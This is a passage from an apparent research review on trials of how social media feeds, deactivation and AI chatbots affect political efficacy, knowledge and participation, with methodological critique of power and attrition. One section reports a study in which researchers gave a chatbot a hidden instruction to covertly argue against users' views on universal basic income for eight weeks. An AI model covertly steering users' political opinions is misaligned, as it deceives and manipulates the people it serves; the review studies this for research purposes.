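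Zengin's *Stop Blaming Social Media for Everything* describes a trial that repeated this design in the 2024 US presidential election, paying half of 4,971 participants to leave Facebook for the two weeks before the vote. The researchers analyzed data from 4,278 participants and found little evidence that Facebook does dramatic damage. The conference abstract gives no separate estimates for participation or efficacy, so it is unclear whether political activity fell again.

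Trials on WhatsApp are less informative about recommender systems because WhatsApp messages spread through private chats and groups instead of a ranked feed. But the trials can show what happens when people see less hostility. *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections* covers trials before the 2024 elections in Brazil, India and South Africa. For four weeks, some participants avoided photos, videos and other media on WhatsApp, while others limited their use to 10 minutes a day, though Ventura and Tucker (2025) give the limit as five minutes in *Deactivation Experiments*. They report a final sample of 2,220 people, with a control group that changed its behaviour for only three days.

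Participants who cut back saw less misinformation and less uncivil political discussion, but also kept up less with political news. They reported better well-being, and their political attitudes did not change. An earlier trial in Brazil likewise reduced people's recall of false rumours without changing how polarised they were, according to *Deactivation Experiment*, a summary page from the New York University research centre CSMaP.

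If hostile political talk weakens people's belief in their own influence (efficacy), the three-country trial was a good opportunity to see whether that belief recovers. But in a talk also called *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections*, the political attitudes Ventura (2025) sets out to test are polarisation and views of candidates, not efficacy.

A much larger trial has the same gap. Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Casual Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe*, plan to test the effect of reducing social media use for two weeks among more than 8,000 people in 23 countries. The four main outcomes are news knowledge, exposure to online hostility, attitudes towards other groups and well-being. *Nature* accepted the study in principle on the basis of its plan, and data collection was due to run throughout 2026. The researchers have withheld their pilot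 results so that others can try to predict the findings.

If half the participants cut their use, the full trial should be able to detect effects as small as about 0.06 SD, but the sample from a typical country, about 350 people, could detect only effects of around 0.3 SD or larger. The researchers plan to release the data, which would help research on civic agency only if some of the surveys included suitable questions.

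### Two weeks without ChatGPT

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) reports a similar trial of AI assistants. The researchers recruited 625 people in the United States who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. Most used ChatGPT mainly for work and other practical tasks. The researchers randomly assigned 306 participants to stop using AI assistants for fourteen days and 319 to stop for one day.

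A browser extension blocked common AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. It could not detect the use of other assistants on phones, so the researchers also asked participants about it. Among participants who completed the survey at the end of the two weeks, 81% of the fourteen-day group and 92% of the control group had fully complied.

The table shows the main social and psychological differences between the groups. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if stopping had no effect. A Q-value is a p-value adjusted for the number of outcomes tested.

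| Outcome | When measured | Effect of stopping (SD) | p | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | During the two weeks | −0.10 | 0.028 | Not adjusted |
| Social support | During the two weeks | +0.10 | 0.015 | 0.037 |
| In-person interactions | During the two weeks | +0.18 | 0.019 | 0.037 |
| Loneliness | Two weeks afterwards | −0.16 | 0.016 | 0.047 |
| Competence | Two weeks afterwards | +0.18 | 0.004 | 0.022 |
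| Autonomy | Two weeks afterwards | +0.18 | 0.025 | 0.050 |

The fall in loneliness was small, and stopping had no significant effect on mood or overall well-being. Daily reports add some support, because the gap in how many people each group interacted with widened over the two weeks. In 7.7% of written answers, participants described asking people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or working through ideas with colleagues.

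These results suggest that an assistant can replace human contact even when people use it for practical tasks, which supports the first step of the displacement pathway. The second step, from less contact to less civic agency, remains untested. Some of the contact that an assistant replaces, such as phoning a sister for a recipe, is unlikely to lead to civic activity.

Time spent on AI each day made no difference to the fall in loneliness, but loneliness fell more among people with older ChatGPT accounts. This is what one would expect if AI gradually displaced human contact. However, the researchers did not assign account age at random, and early adopters may differ from later users in many ways.

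The results closest to civic agency came from the follow-up survey two weeks after the trial, when everyone could use AI again. People who had stopped for fourteen days felt more competent and more autonomous, or in control of their own choices. Neither difference had been significant when the fourteen days ended.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that such effects may take longer than two weeks to develop. This is plausible, since someone who has spent two weeks writing her own emails may realise only later that she can manage without help. But by then she has her assistant back, and may feel more capable for that reason. The effect may also have stayed the same between the two surveys, because a difference can be significant in one and not in the other by chance. Showing a delayed onset would require testing directly whether the effect had grown.

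Attrition, the loss of participants before the end of a study, is a more serious problem. The 442 people who answered the follow-up survey included 76% of the fourteen-day group but only 66% of the control group. If control participants who felt capable were less willing to complete the follow-up, the fourteen-day group would look more competent even if stopping had no effect.

Allcott and colleagues' check on dropouts gives an idea of how large this bias could be. Matching the response rates would require removing about 14% of the fourteen-day group's answers. If the scores follow a bell curve, removing the highest 14% would lower the group's average by about 0.26 SD, more than the whole estimated effect. That is a worst case, and adjusting for people's earlier scores would reduce it. But the result is still much less robust to dropout than the fall in participation in the 2020 trial.

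Testing many outcomes also increases the risk of a false positive. After adjustment for this, the competence result remains reasonably strong, but the autonomy result is right at the conventional limit of 0.05. Judging by a comparison of the Q-values and p-values, the adjustment covered about six tests in the follow-up survey and did not account for earlier tests of the same outcomes.

The trial was also too small to measure modest effects well, because Zhao and colleagues designed it to detect differences of 0.3 SD. The p-value for autonomy implies a standard error of about 0.08 SD, so only an estimate of at least 0.16 SD would have been significant. If the true effect were 0.05 SD, the result would usually have been non-significant, and any significant positive estimate would have been at least three times too large.

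Even if both effects are real, they are effects on general competence and autonomy, which differ from political efficacy. Someone may feel more in control of their working day and still be sure that the council ignores them. Some of the gain might carry over to internal efficacy, which is related to general self-confidence. If felt competence and internal efficacy correlated at 0.3, and this correlation reflected only the effect of competence on efficacy, a rise of 0.18 SD in felt competence would raise internal efficacy by about 0.05 SD. There is less reason to expect a change in external efficacy, because two weeks without ChatGPT do not make institutions more responsive.

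### Who takes part and what they do instead

Deactivation trials can include only people who are willing to stop. About one in 530 of the Facebook users Meta invited ended up in the main analysis of the 2020 trial. These participants were more liberal and more engaged with civic content than Facebook users in general. The researchers weighted the sample to correct for such differences, but weighting can't correct for characteristics that nobody recorded. A woman who runs a residents' group on Facebook might refuse to leave for six weeks even for $150. Someone who relies on ChatGPT to write to officials in her second language might turn down $40 a week. The trials may underrepresent both the people whose civic agency benefits most from social media or AI and those who would find it hardest to stop.

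The results also depend on what people do instead. In the 2020 trial, control participants who let the researchers track their phones spent about 43 minutes a day in the Facebook app. Participants who stayed off Facebook spent about 11 extra minutes a day on Instagram, other social media and news apps. The companion paper reports that other phone apps of all kinds took up most of the time freed from Facebook and all the time freed from Instagram. Some of these apps also have ranked feeds. If every ranked feed lowered efficacy equally, replacing one with another would produce no effect, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that feeds are harmless.

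Improved mood does not reliably indicate a gain in civic agency. The companion paper found that staying off Facebook improved an index of happiness, anxiety and depression by 0.060 SD, even though the same people became less politically active. The estimate for Instagram was 0.041 SD, but it was not significant after adjustment for the number of outcomes.

People's own reports can also conflict with other records. At the follow-up in the ChatGPT trial, the fourteen-day group reported spending 0.43 SD less time on AI than the control group, but usage data from the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference. In the French trial, a survey firm checked whether accounts were inactive. Yet among participants who had agreed to leave Facebook and received no messages, only about 38% said midway through that they had not looked at it at all. Many of them either broke the agreement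 or misunderstood the question. There is no official record of efficacy that could be used to correct such errors.

Participants also know the break will end. Arceneaux and colleagues point out that people who expect to return to Facebook may see little need to form new habits, such as finding another source of news. Someone who left for good might start reading a local paper or going to meetings. Participants leave while most of their friends stay, so these trials can't show what a society without the platform would be like. Arceneaux and colleagues suggest paying groups of friends to leave together, which would reveal some of these social effects.

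A temporary break can change later behaviour. In the weeks after the 2020 trial ended, people who had stayed off Facebook for six weeks spent 23% less time on it than the control group. Allcott and colleagues surveyed participants again in December and found no significant effect on perceived legitimacy. Asking about efficacy several months later would have shown whether it gradually recovered after people cut back on Facebook.

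## Experiments that change what the feed shows

Deactivation trials take away a whole platform, including its groups, petitions and ranking. To study ranking alone, researchers let people stay on the platform and change only which posts they see, or in what order. A participant can still post about her bus route and sign a neighbour's petition, but her feed might show the newest posts first instead of those an algorithm predicts she will click on. If her group's civic agency then diverged from the control group's, the cause would be the change to the feed, since both groups kept access to the platform.

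This separation is rarely complete, because people spend more time on a feed that suits them. Making a feed duller also reduces the time people spend on the platform, so some of the effect may come from that reduction.

### Chronological feeds in the 2020 election

Meta and outside academics ran the best-known trial of this kind on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US presidential election. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) describes how the researchers recruited users in August 2020 and randomly gave some of them a chronological feed, with the newest posts at the top, for three months. The control group kept the usual algorithmic feed.

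The chronological feed cut uncivil content on Facebook by almost half but raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. Users also liked, reshared and commented less. They spent much less time on both platforms and more on TikTok and YouTube.

The researchers had predicted that a chronological feed would reduce political participation online and offline. Iyer reports no difference between the groups in participation, turnout, polarisation or knowledge of the election. In the deactivation trial from the same election, people who left Facebook posted about politics less and signed fewer online petitions. Together, the trials suggest that these activities depended more on access to the platform than on how it ordered posts.

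But the participants' friends kept their algorithmic feeds, so the algorithm still influenced what those friends saw and shared. Three months may also have been too short for political effects to develop.

There is also a dispute about what the trial compared. Meta temporarily changed its ranking around the election. If these changes made the algorithmic feed milder than usual, the control group had an unusual feed, and the results may not apply to Meta's normal ranking. Random assignment does not solve this, because it ensures only a fair comparison between the two feeds as they were that autumn. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) cites a critical letter about the Meta research when warning that platforms can change their algorithms during a study without the researchers knowing. The dispute matters most for the findings on misinformation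 and polarisation. It is less clear that milder ranking would have hidden an effect on turnout.

Another trial in the same project did measure political efficacy. It removed every reshared post from some users' Facebook feeds. These users saw less political news and less content from untrustworthy sources. Iyer reports no statistically distinguishable effect on political efficacy, confidence in political institutions or belief in the election's legitimacy.

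This counts against a large, quick effect of viral content on efficacy. But Iyer gives neither the estimate nor its margin of error, so it is unclear how small an effect the trial could have detected. Reshared posts also include both scandals and appeals for help with a local campaign, and removing both could leave average efficacy unchanged if their effects cancelled out.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

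The Meta trials changed feeds that people had already used for years. Gauthier and colleagues also tested what happens when people start using an algorithmic feed. In 2023, X let users choose between a chronological feed of accounts they followed and an algorithmic one that reordered those posts and added others, so the researchers could run a trial without X's cooperation. They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov and paid them to keep to a randomly assigned feed for seven weeks that summer. The main sample is the 4,965 people who completed the final survey. About 85% of them said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

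The trial was effectively two experiments, because participants had started with different feeds. About half of the 1,206 who had been using the chronological feed switched to the algorithmic one, and about half of the 3,759 who had been using the algorithmic feed switched to the chronological one. The rest of each group kept their original feed and served as controls.

Switching the algorithm on moved political opinions to the right. About 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who kept the chronological feed. The shift was 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. The algorithm did not detectably change which party people supported, or how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than towards the other.

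Switching the algorithm off had almost no effect on the same index. The estimate was 0.02 SD, and its p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.03 to +0.06 SD. A full reversal would have been −0.12 SD, which the experiment was large enough to detect.

These are changes in belief, not civic agency. Gauthier and colleagues report no results for political efficacy, turnout or other civic participation. They do report results for "engagement", by which they mean use of X. It rose by 0.14 SD when the algorithm was switched on and fell by 0.06 SD when it was switched off, though the fall was not statistically significant.

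Its data on what the feeds showed are more relevant. Some participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts they would see in each feed. News organisations accounted for about 27 of every 100 posts in the chronological feed and 11 in the algorithmic one. After adjusting for differences between users, the estimated reduction was 58%. Posts from political activists were 27% more common in the algorithmic feed, and posts from entertainment accounts were 21% more common.

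The study provides direct evidence that an algorithm can displace news, which is one way AI curation might reduce civic agency. But it did not test whether users knew less as a result, and it did not separate local from national news, so it does not show whether users missed local information such as the date of a planning meeting.

### Why switching off did not reverse the effect

Gauthier and colleagues think the algorithm had a lasting effect because it led people to follow new accounts. Those who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of political activists. The researchers then compared what people who had and had not switched would see in a chronological feed. Posts from conservative accounts were 60% more common for those who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm, so someone who switched back would have kept part of its selection.

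Among people who already used the algorithm, switching it off did not significantly change what kinds of accounts they followed. Their chronological feeds still contained posts from accounts they might have discovered through the algorithm.

The explanation is plausible, but the trial did not test it directly, because nobody was assigned to switch the algorithm on and later off. The two experiments also involved different kinds of people, as users who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more educated and more likely to use X for serious news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured. For example, someone who avoids algorithmic feeds because she values control might react to one differently from someone who has never thought about them.

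If the explanation is right, switching off an algorithm may not reveal any harm it did earlier, partly because people still follow the accounts it led them to. Suppose an algorithm led a woman to follow several accounts that mock local politics, and she gradually stopped expecting anything from her council. A chronological feed would still show her those accounts, so her political efficacy might not recover. A study that only switched the algorithm off could also miss a benefit, if the algorithm had introduced her to a residents' group that she still follows.

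The loss of news seems easier to reverse. Switching the algorithm on did not change how many news outlets people followed, and switching it off brought more news posts back into their feeds. A study that switches the algorithm off could therefore detect effects of how much news people currently see, but miss effects of the accounts they have come to follow.

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that users continuing to follow accounts they found through the algorithm could also explain why the chronological feed had no political effects on Facebook and Instagram. The Meta trial cannot confirm this, because it did not introduce the algorithm to people who had never used it. X is an unusually political platform, and its algorithm favoured conservative posts at the time, so the effects of switching an algorithm on may differ elsewhere.

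### Months of re-ranked feeds

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternatives to the platforms' own ranking, besides a chronological feed, on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. The 9,386 participants installed a browser extension that intercepted each feed as it loaded. The extension sent the text of the first few dozen posts to the researchers' server, where a program could reorder, remove or add posts before the feed appeared. The control group's posts passed through the same server unchanged, with the same delay, so participants could not guess their group from the loading time.

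Two of the programs moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. One of these also moved down posts containing insults and moral outrage. The two programs moved the average post by about 30% of the list's length, or 15 places in a list of 50. The other three programs inserted new posts. One chose posts that contradicted stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans, one chose political posts likely to interest both, and one added news from 95 credible outlets.

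Taken together, the five programs reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations. On a scale from 0 to 100, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other narrowed by about 1.5 points. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. The programs had no detectable effect on well-being, empathy for the other party's supporters, support for partisan violence or knowledge of the news. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (by 0.038 standard deviations) on an index that included whether they had learned something useful or made a meaningful connection.

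The programs hardly changed how long people spent on the platforms. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X. The trial therefore separated the effects of curation from the effects of time spent much better than the chronological feed trial did.

Even the program that added news, which could make up as much as 15% of the feed, did not make people significantly better at telling real headlines from altered ones. If adding news posts doesn't noticeably improve knowledge, the missing news on X may not reduce it much either. Participants may have scrolled past the extra posts or already heard the main stories elsewhere.

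The trial's surveys did not measure political efficacy or civic participation. This was a missed opportunity to test whether discouraging content lowers efficacy, because one group spent months with less outrage in its feeds. The extension sometimes showed a question in the feed about interest in politics, and Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on the answers, though few people responded. The rise in trust is encouraging, since people who trust others have more reason to join a residents' association, but it does not show that they would join or that they expect the association to succeed.

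Participants also had less exposure to the new feeds than the trial's six-month length suggests. The programs worked only in desktop browsers, so participants still saw ordinary feeds on their phones. The programs started between early September and late October, and the last survey was in mid-January, so most participants had used the new feeds for only about three to four months.

Stray and colleagues argue that this was long enough to measure a stable effect, because users usually adapt to algorithm changes within about three months. That may be true of habits such as how long people scroll, but efficacy might change more slowly.

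### Following new creators for five months

Algorithms can also influence people by introducing them to new accounts. In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of following new accounts. They recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube, and encouraged some to follow five new creators from August to December 2024.

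Some participants received recommendations for progressive creators who mostly discussed politics. Others received recommendations for creators who mostly made videos about subjects such as food, fashion or comedy but occasionally covered progressive causes. A third group received recommendations for creators who avoided politics altogether, and a control group received none. Managers of the programme that supported many of the progressive creators helped to design the study, but only the academics had access to the data.

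Recommendations alone had a modest effect on what people watched, so the main results concern participants who could also earn $20 from each of nine quizzes about the creators' videos. These participants reported watching 11 to 15 more videos per creator than the control group and spent about 10% more time on social media. Those who followed non-political creators also spent more time on social media, so comparing them with the other groups helps separate the effect of political content from the effect of extra use.

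The researchers tested political knowledge shortly before the election and again in January 2025. The control group answered 43% of the questions correctly in the first test and 57% in the second. The table gives the difference for each quiz group, in percentage points.

| Creators followed | Before the election | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly political | +19 | +14 |
| Mostly non-political, with some politics | +10 | +8 |
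| Non-political | +5 | +6 |

This is good evidence that following political creators can increase political knowledge. The gain among people who followed non-political creators suggests that roughly 30% to 40% of the effect came from using social media more. But each test had only three questions, such as which state Tim Walz governed, so it measured awareness of national news and not the ability to influence a decision. People who were paid for their attention may also have learned more than ordinary followers would.

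Only participants who followed the mostly political creators reported paying significantly closer attention to politics in both surveys. The others learned something but did not come to see themselves as more attentive to politics.

The creators also affected opinions. Just before the election, people who followed either kind of progressive creator held policy views about 0.1 SD more liberal than those who followed non-political creators. Part of this gap seemed to come from the non-political group moving slightly to the right. The gap had disappeared by January, but followers of the progressive creators still directed more donations to liberal causes.

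Chmel and colleagues found no evidence that following the creators increased offline participation, including voter registration, turnout and attendance at protests. "Political engagement" rose by 0.36 SD before the election among people who followed the mostly political creators, but the study uses that term for a combined measure of knowledge and attention, not participation.

The researchers note that turnout in 2024 was already unusually high, which left less room for an increase. The trial also had little power to detect a change in official turnout, because only 1,771 participants agreed to be matched to voting records. If they were spread evenly across the groups, each quiz group would have had about 136 and the control group 272. With turnout at 75%, a comparison between a quiz group and the control group could reliably detect only differences of about 13 percentage points or more.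 Adjusting for past voting would make smaller differences detectable, but an effect of 2 or 3 points would still be easy to miss.

### What the trials could have detected

The table estimates the smallest effect that each trial had an 80% chance of detecting, based on the precision of its published results.

| Trial | Time from the change to the last survey | Findings closest to civic agency | Smallest reliably detectable effect (SD) |
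|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram (Iyer) | 3 months | No difference in participation, turnout or knowledge | Iyer gives no standard errors |
| Switching X's algorithm on (Gauthier and colleagues) | 7 weeks | None reported | 0.12 |
| Switching X's algorithm off (Gauthier and colleagues) | 7 weeks | None reported | 0.06 |
| Re-ranked feeds (Stray and colleagues) | About 3 to 4 months | No effect on news knowledge, more trust in other people | 0.04 |
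| New creators (Chmel and colleagues) | 5 months | More knowledge, no detected rise in offline participation | 0.14 |

The figures are for outcomes the researchers measured, such as policy views on X and hostility between parties in the re-ranking trial. Estimates for external efficacy would probably be less precise, because people's answers to efficacy questions fluctuate more. Even so, the re-ranking trial was almost precise enough to detect a fall of 0.04 SD, the average effect of negative campaigning on efficacy. A few more survey questions would have made it a useful test of whether a less hostile feed raises efficacy by that much within four months.

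The experiment would still have missed a slower effect. In the earlier imaginary example, efficacy falls by 0.019 SD in four months, about a fifth of the eventual fall. Without a baseline survey, detecting that drop would take about 46,000 people per group at the end of the trial. Of the 16,823 people who installed Stray and colleagues' extension and completed the first survey, only 22% answered the last one. At that rate, researchers would have to recruit more than 200,000 people per group.

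## Experiments with AI that talks, advises and persuades

Most trials of AI assistants measure whether people change their opinions after a single conversation arranged by the researchers. These trials provide good evidence about persuasion but little about civic agency. A few recent trials come closer to measuring civic agency because they lasted longer or measured what people did.

### One assigned conversation

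Two typical studies appeared in *Nature* and *Science* in 2025. In the *Science* study, chatbots discussed more than 700 political topics with nearly 77,000 British voters, according to the Spokesman-Review, an American newspaper. In the *Nature* study, chatbots argued for one of the two leading candidates in elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale.

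Chatbots can also outperform campaign advertising. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) asked Americans whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Support was 20 percentage points higher among people who talked to a chatbot arguing for the policy than among people who watched an unrelated video. A video of a human advocate raised support by 13.5 points. In the typical conversation, the participant wrote 68 words and the chatbot wrote 614. The researchers measured opinions immediately afterwards.

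The participants were paid to have these conversations, and a campaign would first have to get people to talk to its chatbot. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) describes research estimating that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 by traditional methods, but that traditional methods can currently reach more people.

It is also hard to tell what in a conversation caused an effect. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) points out that random assignment reveals the effect of giving people a certain kind of chatbot, but not necessarily the effect of what the person and the chatbot then say to each other. For example, among people assigned to a rude chatbot, one may calm it down while another trades insults with it.

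### Eight weeks of covert argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. The researchers built a chatbot platform with web search, voice and other common features, and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, once people were used to the platform, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

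For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone. The chatbot could raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally, such as when someone asked about automation and jobs. A control group of 1,106 people used the same chatbot without the instruction. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI during the final survey. The researchers paid everyone $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

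Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (SD), with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to 0.069. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 SD. If support for a $1,500 monthly payment were counted as votes, covert argument would have moved the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21.

One reason for the difference is that many people never saw the argument. The chatbot raised UBI in only about 3.4% of the treated group's conversations. After five weeks, a third of that group had seen it, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic questions on the home page. Even then, 40% of the treated group never saw UBI mentioned.

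But rarity explains only part of the gap. Assignment to the covert chatbot raised the share of people who heard the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points. If hearing it had been as persuasive as the open conversation, the average effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or 0.18 SD, about five times the actual figure. Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of only 0.068 SD among people who heard the covert argument because of their assignment. The sentences about UBI totaled about 54 words in a typical covert conversation and 212 in a typical open one.

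Some of the effect may also have faded before the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening to bring up UBI in the previous 24 hours, the estimated effect of hearing the argument was 0.14 SD. The researchers did not assign these openings at random, so that comparison is only suggestive.

Users might leave if a company made its chatbot argue more often or more forcefully. People in the covert group were already more likely to say the platform was biased and trying to persuade them, and they were 0.11 SD less willing to keep using it.

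### What eight weeks can show about slow effects

The trial is evidence against a fast build-up of persuasion. The researchers asked one question about UBI in seven weekly surveys, and the estimates ranged from −0.020 to +0.023 SD with no clear upward trend. But each estimate had a standard error of nearly 0.02 SD, so the researchers could have missed a slow rise, such as the 0.010 SD effect that the imaginary feed described earlier would have after two months.

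People who heard more of the argument did not change their minds more. The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings they would give the chatbot. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but the effect on them was no larger. However, if every persuasive conversation had added the same amount, the effects in the two groups would have differed by only about 0.03 SD, which is too little to detect reliably in this trial.

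An earlier pilot on the same platform provides better evidence because it shows how quickly such effects fade. For about a week, half the participants had a chatbot with a hidden instruction to defend social media whenever the subject came up, and the other half had one that gave a balanced account. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with their chatbot. The one-sided chatbot shifted opinions by 0.17 SD at first, but the effect fell to 0.10 SD three weeks later and 0.03 SD after about nine weeks.

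Across the follow-up surveys, this corresponds to a monthly persistence (ρ) of roughly 0.4 to 0.6. If arguments about UBI faded as quickly and exposure stayed at its average level, the effect would level off at about 0.04 to 0.06 SD, however long the covert campaign lasted. The ceiling could be somewhat higher, because exposure increased in the last three weeks. A second survey four weeks later would have directly measured how well the UBI effect lasted, but the researchers cancelled it because the first effect was so small.

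None of this establishes how the assistant affected civic agency, which can fall while opinions stay the same. The appendix also reports results for trust in the platform, attitudes towards AI and the number of messages sent, but not for political efficacy, trust in political institutions or participation.

Adding questions about efficacy would not have been enough. All three groups used an assistant throughout, so comparing them could reveal only the effect of the hidden instruction. If twelve weeks with a chatbot made everyone slightly less ready to form their own judgements, scores would have fallen by a similar amount in each group, and the decline would not have shown up in the comparison.

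The rarity of openings limits some ways of losing civic agency more than others. An assistant that made discouraging remarks about politics would have the same difficulty as one that promoted UBI, since most conversations offer no natural place for such remarks. Delegation doesn't depend on these openings, because someone can get used to letting an assistant think for her when she plans holidays and writes work emails, and then do the same with a ballot measure.

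### Persuading people to act

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured what people did as well as what they thought. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI models tried to persuade participants to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, democratic reform and animal welfare. A control group discussed a neutral subject with an AI. The conversations lasted about seven minutes.

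To sign, participants who said they were willing had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition and press a button. The researchers counted only those who completed every step. They also gave participants chances to donate money to the organisation. The table shows the differences from the control group.

| Action | First experiment | Second experiment |
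|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 points | +19.7 points |
| Chose the organisation over another charity | +11.3 points | +6.1 points |
| Share of a bonus payment donated | +4.9 points | Not measured |
| Clicks on a tedious task that raised money | +2.3 clicks | Not measured |

The effect on clicking was no longer significant when a petition about child poverty was excluded. The effects on signing were large and fairly consistent across the petitions, so this is good evidence that a short conversation can get people to take a small political action. The researchers caution that participants were paid to talk to the AI and that it may be hard to hold people's attention outside the study. Velez and colleagues' results suggest that this matters a great deal.

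Effects on attitudes did not seem to predict effects on actions. In the first experiment, which tested 15 combinations of AI model and instructions, the combinations that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05. In the second experiment, which compared eight persuasion strategies, it was 0.18. These correlations are very uncertain because there were so few conditions. The usual formula gives 95% confidence intervals of about −0.5 to +0.5 for the first experiment and −0.6 to +0.8 for the second. Random error in each condition's estimate would also pull the correlations towards zero.

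The comparison of strategies is more convincing. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst way to get signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. Asking people to plan when and how they would act (implementation intentions) raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the techniques raised it by 23.7. A researcher who chose a strategy by its effect on opinions could therefore have picked the least effective one for getting people to act.

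In exploratory analyses, Hackenburg and colleagues found that attitudes changed mainly among participants who had not already supported the petition, while signing increased mainly among those who had. A study that measured only attitudes would miss most of the increase in signing.

### Whether acting on an AI's prompting shows more agency

A signature is a civic act, so by the simplest count the AI increased civic agency. There is a good case for this view, because many people agree with causes but never act on them, and a conversation that gets them to sign helps them act on what they already believe. Election canvassers do the same, and few people would say that voters who respond to them have lost agency. Under Sharma and colleagues' definition, an action counts against disempowerment if it fits the person's own values and an accurate view of the facts, whoever suggested it.

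The case against counting AI-prompted action as agency is that the AI chose the cause, the action and the moment. Someone who signs a petition because a persuasive system asked her to may be no more ready to start anything herself. Agency also includes being able to say no. If a chatbot could get her to sign a petition for a new road one week and against it the next, the council would learn more about the chatbot than about her from her signatures.

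Researchers could check this by randomly assigning people to an AI that argues for a petition or one that argues for its opposite. If each AI mostly got signatures from people who already agreed with it, the signatures would still reflect citizens' own views. Hackenburg and colleagues' finding about prior supporters suggests this would often happen, but they tested only appeals to sign.

Experiments can also test what people do later without the AI. In the New Haven canvassing experiment, part of the increase in voting lasted until the next year's election. The petition experiments had no comparable follow-up, so it is unknown whether signers became more likely to write to an MP or organise their own petition. Alscher and Costa's study of German pupils gives some reason to doubt that they did, since signing petitions one year did not reliably predict signing them the next.

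### Knowledge with and without the assistant

*Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,147 British residents. Most of the researchers were at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Participants used either a chatbot or internet search to research two of four subjects: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy. Before and afterwards, they rated how far they agreed with true and false statements.

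Doing research with either a chatbot or a search tool made people more likely to believe true statements and less likely to believe false ones. The chatbot group finished in about 18 minutes and the search group in about 20. In a separate study with 1,711 participants, instructing the chatbot to flatter people's views or to persuade them made no detectable difference to what they learned.

The title slightly overstates the evidence. The estimated benefit of research was 0.26 on the scale of the statistical model, and the difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to +0.13. Chatbots could therefore have been anywhere from about a third less effective than search to 50% more effective. The researchers had defined differences within 0.05 of zero as negligible, but the interval extends well beyond that. Still, the results count against the fear that chatbots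 leave people much worse informed than search does.

The trial also measured trust in institutions, experts, the media and technology, and this trust changed in much the same way in both groups. The trial did not measure efficacy.

*BallotBot* (Ash, Galletta and Opocher, 2025) studied voters' knowledge closer to a real decision. Before California's November 2024 votes on ballot measures, the researchers gave 1,463 voters either the official voter guide or a chatbot that drew its answers from the guide. Participants then took a quiz with their assigned source open. On questions whose answers lay deep in the guide, the voter-guide group got 76% right, and the chatbot group scored 14 percentage points higher. The chatbot group was also much less likely to be very sure of a wrong answer. Chatbot users spent 80% longer looking into their own questions, and 12% of them opened information about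 other ballot measures, compared with 7% of the voter-guide group.

A week later participants took another quiz without the guide or the chatbot. Both groups got about 66% right. The chatbot had helped people find answers but had not taught them more than the guide did. This may be because participants often pasted quiz questions straight into the chatbot, which made up about a third of all requests.

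That is not a loss of ability, because the chatbot group did no worse than the other group once both had lost their source. Ash and colleagues had no group without a source, so they can't say how much either source taught people. The temporary gain may be enough for a voter who can consult the chatbot while filling in a postal ballot. It would be less useful at a public meeting, where she has to follow the argument and reply.

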